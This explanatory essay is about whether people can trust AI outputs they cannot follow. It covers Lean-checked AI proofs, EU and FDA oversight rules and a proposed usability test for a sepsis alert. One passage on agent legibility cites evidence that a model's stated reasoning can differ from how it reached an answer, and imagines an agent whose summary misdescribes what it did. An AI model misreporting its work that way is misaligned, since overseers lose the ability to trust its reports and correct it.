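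How a company releases a proof also matters. Anthropic gave two researchers, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, the chance to announce one of its earlier results and write it up in a form that is easier to understand, and paid them for it. OpenAI published its October results without such an explanation. Aaronson points out that the first approach lets a company choose who explains its discoveries, while the second leaves mathematicians racing to do difficult work for little credit.

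### Can reliability replace understanding?

In a 2025 post about machine learning on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow suggested that people board planes because flying has proved safe, not because they know how planes stay up. Philosophers and computer scientists had already been arguing about this kind of trust for some years.

Alex John London argued in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that evidence of accuracy in a particular use should count for more than an explanation. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that plausible medical theories have led to harmful treatments. One reply is that a model's record of accuracy can go out of date because a hospital's patients, equipment and software change, whereas aspirin stays the same.

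Juan Durán and Nico Formanek took a similar position on computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They held that people can be justified in trusting a result without following the computation if a reliable process produced it. The grounds for calling the process reliable include tests of the software, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The last of these suggests an objection, because the experts who vouch for the process still need some understanding, even if the user doesn't.

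Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants developers to use models simple enough for people to follow, instead of adding explanations to complicated ones, because such explanations can misrepresent what the model does. She holds that simple models are often just as accurate for data in a table, such as age and number of previous arrests. The reply is that simple models may be less accurate for images or weather. A person can also follow every step of a simple model and still not know whether its prediction is right.

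#### With a proof checker

The VP ≠ VNP proofs support London's side, but for a reason that does not apply to medicine. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems before the October release, and the model solved roughly one in ten. Doctors could not use a diagnostic system that failed nine times in ten, because they could not pick out the right answers. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and the AI that writes the proofs does not have to be reliable as long as Lean is.

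Durán and Formanek's account fits the checker better than it fits the AI. The day after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, two Lean groups, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean itself, announced that they had "full confidence" in it. They could vouch for the proof because they understood Lean, although mathematicians could not follow the argument. Rudin's remedy would not make the theorem more certain, because even if people could understand how Claude worked, its proofs would still have to pass the same checker.

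#### Without one

No program can check a forecast that a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis. The hospital has to rely on the model's record with similar patients, and a change takes time to appear in that record. Suppose the true risk on a new ward is 20% and the model still gives 10%. Among the first ten patients, about two would develop sepsis instead of one, but two or more cases would occur 26% of the time even if the model were right. After 100 patients, there would be about 20 cases, ten more than forecast. The error would then be obvious, because at a risk of 10% there would be only about a 0.2% chance of at least 20 cases.

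Rudin's approach could sometimes reveal the fault sooner. If the ward's laboratory reported a blood test in different units, a doctor who could see how the model used the result might notice with the first patient. But looking inside the model would not help if the ward's patients were sicker in some way that the model did not measure. Only the record would show that, so a hospital has reason to want both.

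Policy forecasts, such as the 1951 estimate of an attack on Yugoslavia, often have no useful track record. Understanding matters most in these cases, because an official who can see the reasoning can at least dispute a premise, even though the official cannot tell from it whether the odds are right.

### What a proof checker settles

Suppose a journal editor must decide whether to publish Claude's paper. The editor is responsible for the decision and cannot check 70 pages of unfamiliar argument in the time available, so the first two parts of the test for oversight failure are met. The third part is not met, because Lean checks the argument independently. The editor can accept that the proof is valid without understanding it, and oversight has not failed.

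This depends on somebody other than Claude having read the formal theorem and its definitions. Claude wrote those too, and Lean cannot check whether they match the claim in the paper's title. If nobody has compared them, the editor has an independent check that the proof is valid, but not that it proves what the title claims.

A valid proof also does little to help a teacher explain a result. Hearing that 73,000 lines of code passed doesn't tell a student why the permanent is harder than the determinant. In *Why read proofs anymore?*, a dialogue on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow and Gasarch agree that people should still know how to prove simple things, and perhaps a few harder ones, much as children still learn their times tables.

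They are less sure that anyone needs to understand a proof to extend it. Mathematicians mostly read proofs to learn techniques, but Fortnow points out that someone with a related conjecture could now ask ChatGPT to prove it from the old proof. This works when the person already has a conjecture, but deciding whether a technique could ever help with P versus NP, or where it would fail, requires an idea of why it worked before. Fortnow made this kind of judgement when he said that the proof of VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for P versus NP, and Lean doesn't help with such judgements.

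A proof checker also cannot detect that someone is asking the wrong question. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) warns readers not to conclude that P ≠ NP is now settled too. Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, while ordinary computers can manipulate the bits of a number and may find shortcuts that way. An official responsible for a country's encryption could read that AI has proved "the algebraic version of P ≠ NP" and infer that codes are now provably safe. Online encryption depends on the difficulty of problems such as splitting large numbers into their prime factors, which the theorem does not cover. The abstract of Anthropic's paper states that P versus NP remains open, and that sentence would be more useful to the official than the entire Lean proof.

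## Laws that require interpretable outputs

Few AI systems have a proof checker to verify their outputs, so lawmakers often rely on people to catch mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to produce outputs that people can interpret. American rules leave some medical software unregulated if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. Safety under both sets of rules depends partly on how well people understand the software, but neither sets a minimum level of understanding.

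### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Duty | Who owes it |
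|---|---|
| Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately (Article 13) | Provider |
| Supply clear instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider |
| Enable the people assigned to oversight to interpret outputs correctly (Article 14) | Provider |
| Follow the instructions, carry out the oversight measures and suspend use if risks arise (Article 26) | Deployer |

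*Article 13* requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it and what could reduce it. Where applicable, they must also explain how to interpret the output.

Besides interpreting outputs correctly, overseers must be able under *Article 14* to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer's duties in the last row of the table come from a summary by VDE, a German engineering association.

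The two articles protect different readers. Article 13 is about deployers, which are usually organisations. A hospital's data team may understand the instructions when the nurse who receives an alert does not. Article 14 covers the nurse if the hospital has assigned the nurse to oversee the system, but it only requires the provider to *enable* correct interpretation, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't specify how many nurses would have to misread an alert before the provider had broken the law.

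For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The European Commission notes exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, according to an earlier document from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

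### How a provider could prove compliance

To show that they comply, providers will have to have a quality management system and undergo a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Technical standards are meant to specify the details. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

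The standard for human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents lists clauses on how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and how to support them in interpreting outputs. One heading is "Testing for automation bias", but the headings on interpretation mention support and training material, not testing.

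A test for automation bias would not replace a comprehension test. A nurse who distrusts every alert has no automation bias, but may still think a 10% chance of sepsis means the patient is safe.

BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is not specific to any sector, so it would be a poor place to set a single pass mark. The draft could instead require each provider to choose a pass mark, justify it and publish the result.

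Spain's AI supervisory agency has published practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the European standards are ready (AESIA, 2025). International guidance is also in preparation, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists it among the documents that should guide compliance testing.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can review

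The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including a lot of software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four criteria. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet all of them:

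1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

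An AI that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, however well it explains itself. For other software, the fourth criterion often matters most. FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the information it needs about each patient, and why that information matters
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, and on whose data
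- the facts about the particular patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing data

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure. It meets the criterion because it identifies the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches them, and points out gaps in the record.

Another tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. It fails because doctors cannot see exactly which information it uses, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which factors most influenced a suggestion.

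All these faults are gaps in what the developer discloses, and a developer could fill them with documentation too long for doctors to finish. To prevent this, FDA advises developers to avoid "information overload", put the information that matters most for the decision first, and make further detail available. The law firm Covington sees a much stronger emphasis on usability in this guidance than in the 2022 version.

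But the guidance says only that developers "may need" to carry out usability testing "in some cases", and it does not specify how many clinicians should take part or how many should succeed. This is a weakness because the exemption replaces FDA's review with the clinician's. If clinicians cannot review the recommendations, there may be no independent check, and the software would meet the conditions for an oversight failure. The case for testing is therefore strongest for the software that FDA does not regulate.

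### Why time-critical software fails the fourth criterion

The FDA does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, so a clinician may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

Whether FDA regulates a program can depend on how far ahead it predicts. FDA does not intend to regulate software that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart problems. If the same software predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device, as it does a sepsis alarm.

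FDA oversees software that fails the criterion rather than banning it, which is sensible when users have no time to oversee it themselves. Covington points out that FDA has not defined "time-critical". A timed test could help. If clinicians typically need four minutes to review a recommendation properly but have only two, the use would be time-critical for that software. If a better display cut the review to one minute, the same use might no longer be time-critical.

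Covington also describes the guidance as silent on AI. The guidance mentions AI as one method that software might use, but it does not explain how, for example, a chatbot for doctors could meet the fourth criterion.

### Human factors tests for regulated devices

FDA has much more detailed advice for the devices it does regulate. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), it asks manufacturers to identify "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Reading a display can be a critical task. In a hypothetical example, users enter a patient's weight in pounds because they have not noticed that the device accepts only kilograms.

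Manufacturers then test the final design with people like its real users:

- At least 15 people from each distinct group take part, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30.
- The manufacturer's own employees normally cannot take part.
- Conditions resemble real use, with dim lighting, several alarms or other distractions where relevant.
- Participants get the training that real users would get. Some time then passes before the test, from an hour to several days, because people forget.
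- The manufacturer defines success for each task in advance.
- Observers watch what people do, and use open questions to test knowledge that they cannot observe. They interview participants only afterwards.

If users make serious errors and the manufacturer proposes better training or clearer instructions, it has to show with new test data that the change works.

The figure of 15 comes partly from a study of 60 software users, in which random samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and always at least 90%. FDA warns that no formula gives the right number of participants for a particular device. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of including at least one who makes a misreading that affects 1 user in 10, but only a 14% chance if the misreading affects 1 in 100.

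FDA deliberately sets no numerical pass mark for these tests, because their purpose is to find out why errors happen. This can be stricter than a pass mark. In another hypothetical example, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. If there were 15 participants, 80% got it right, which might count as a pass elsewhere. Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer interviews the participants, finds that the screen is confusing, redesigns it and tests it again. But a hospital buying the device does not learn what share of its nurses will use it correctly.

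The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but its core expectations did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The changes the FDA lists concern definitions, documentation and a deleted report outline, as the consultancy Research Collective notes, and none concerns the number of test users.

*FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) describes three categories of submission, and only the third calls for a report with this kind of testing. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a company that modifies a device in a way that affects critical tasks can sometimes give a rationale instead, but it needs objective evidence that its existing safeguards still work.

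An AI update makes such evidence harder to provide. The screen may look the same while the model makes different mistakes, and users may have learned to look for the old ones.

### The Singapore Consensus on AI agents

AI agents make oversight harder because an overseer may have to understand a long series of actions as well as a single output. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus on priorities for AI safety research. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes legibility among ten principles.

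Legibility here means that people can understand an agent's plan, its choice of tools and the steps in its reasoning. This differs from the sense used so far, in which an output is legible if its overseer can tell whether it is right. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish legibility from auditability, meaning that someone can reconstruct what an agent did. Suppose an agent tidies a customer database and leaves a log of 3,000 lines. The log may make its work auditable, but a manager would more easily understand a summary such as "Merged 40 pairs of records with the same email address".

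Developers are responsible for building displays that explain the agent's work. Deployers decide which decisions are important enough to flag to users as they happen. They need to choose carefully because people who have to approve too many actions start approving them without scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues call approval fatigue.

The principle is voluntary and includes no test of whether people understand the explanations. Such a test would not be enough, because Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The manager might understand the sentence about the 40 pairs even if the agent had instead merged people who shared a surname.

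### What the rules leave out

| Rule | What people should be able to do | Tests with users | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpret outputs correctly and use them appropriately | Not specified in the articles | None |
| FDA exemption, fourth criterion | Review the basis for a recommendation | "May need" them in some cases | None |
| FDA human factors guidance | Carry out critical tasks without serious errors | At least 15 people per user group | None, but serious errors need analysis |
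| Singapore legibility principle | Understand an agent's plan, tools and reasoning | Not specified | None |

A standard or a purchasing contract could set a pass mark for AI, so lawmakers would not have to amend the AI Act to add one. The 16-of-20 rule for medicine leaflets, for example, comes from a guideline.

### A draft of a testable requirement

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next 12 hours. Nurses and junior doctors would use the estimate to decide whether to call a senior doctor. The hospital could include the following requirement in its contract. The numbers are illustrative, and another use would need different ones.

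| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Users | 100 ward nurses and 100 junior doctors with no ties to the provider take the test at least a day after normal training. Each group must pass separately. |
| Time | Participants have 90 seconds per alert, the typical time on a real ward, with realistic interruptions. |
| Comprehension | After the first alert, at least 90 of the 100 people in each group correctly state what it predicts, by when and how likely it is. |
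| Error detection | Each person then judges 20 alerts, of which four contain a planted fault. Each group catches at least 80% of the faulty alerts and wrongly rejects at most 10% of the sound ones. |
| Decisions | Each person decides about 20 other past patients, 10 with the system's estimate and 10 without. The estimate produces at least half of the benefit that an ideal user would get from it. |
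| Retesting | The provider repeats the relevant parts after an update. |

In the comprehension test, a correct answer for an estimate of 10% would be that about 1 in 10 such patients will develop sepsis within 12 hours. "The patient has sepsis" and "the patient is fine" would both be wrong. With 100 people per group, the result is fairly reliable. An alert that only 80% of all nurses understood would have less than a 1% chance of passing, compared with a 99% chance for one that 95% understood.

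Nobody can check a single probability, so the faults planted in an error-detection test have to be ones that a careful user could find in the time allowed, such as a blood result from the wrong patient or a missing temperature that the system treated as normal. Two pass marks stop a group from passing by accepting or rejecting every alert.

**Decisions.** Participants may understand an alert, catch its faults and still make no better decisions, as the radiologists' experience suggests. To measure this, count a call to a senior doctor as a cost of 1 and a missed case of sepsis as a cost of 10. In a group of 100 patients, 10 of whom develop sepsis, the results might be:

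| | Calls | Cases missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the estimate | 40 | 3 | 70 |
| Staff with the estimate | 26 | 2 | 46 |
| Ideal user of the estimate | 20 | 1 | 30 |

The estimate saved the staff 24 of a possible 40, or 60%, so it passes. The provider should also publish the margin of error for the ideal user's result.

If an update changes what users see, the provider repeats the whole test. If it changes only the model, the provider repeats the parts on errors and decisions, with new patients and new kinds of fault. As under the FDA's rules, the provider could instead show evidence that the change makes no difference, but showing that the screen is unchanged would not be enough.

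### Objections to the requirement

**The test would cost too much.** It takes about an hour and a half per participant and 300 hours in total. At 100 euros an hour, paying the participants would cost 30,000 euros, before the cost of preparing the cases and running the sessions. A provider that sells to 50 hospitals would spend 600 euros per hospital on participants, but a hospital that built its own tool would pay the full amount.

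As with leaflets, the provider could start with small tests, using the FDA's minimum of 15 people per group, and pay for the full test only after fixing the obvious problems. Hospitals could also share test cases. Systems that can do little harm could have smaller tests, but the full test is justified for sepsis because a missed case can kill.

**Providers would game the test.** A provider could coach participants, choose faults that are easy to spot or, as with leaflets, keep retesting until it passed by luck.

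An independent laboratory should therefore recruit the participants, keep the cases secret and take the faults from reports of real incidents. The provider should have to register every attempt before it starts and publish the failures. Even then, participants will probably be more alert than they are on a night shift, particularly when a fifth of the test's alerts are faulty. The test measures whether staff can catch errors in the time they have, so the hospital would also have to audit a sample of real alerts to find out whether staff still catch them after six months.

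**Such a law would encourage oversimplified outputs.** Almost everyone would understand "High risk: call a doctor", but the message hides whether the chance of sepsis is 15% or 60%. Models trained to give solutions that are easy to check can also become less accurate.

This would be a serious objection to a test of comprehension alone. The decision part measures both kinds of loss, because decisions should get worse when a simple message leaves out something important, and also when nobody has time to read a precise one. If every ward should call a doctor at the same level of risk, a simple instruction may be all the nurse needs. An instruction would work less well if wards had different thresholds, so the test should include patients from several wards. The provider could also put the instruction first and the percentage beneath it, in line with FDA's advice on information overload.

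**Each group of users has to pass separately.** A combined score can hide a group that does badly. Suppose 80 doctors and 20 nurses take the same test, and 76 of the doctors but only 14 of the nurses understand the alert. The combined score is 90%, which would be a pass, although 3 in 10 nurses did not understand the alert.

No test can cover every difference between users. FDA separates users into groups when they have different tasks or when their differences would probably affect how they use the device. For example, a hospital with many nurses trained abroad might add them as a third group if the alerts relied on difficult English. If the doctors passed but the nurses did not, the hospital could let only the doctors use the system, or give the nurses a different display and test that.
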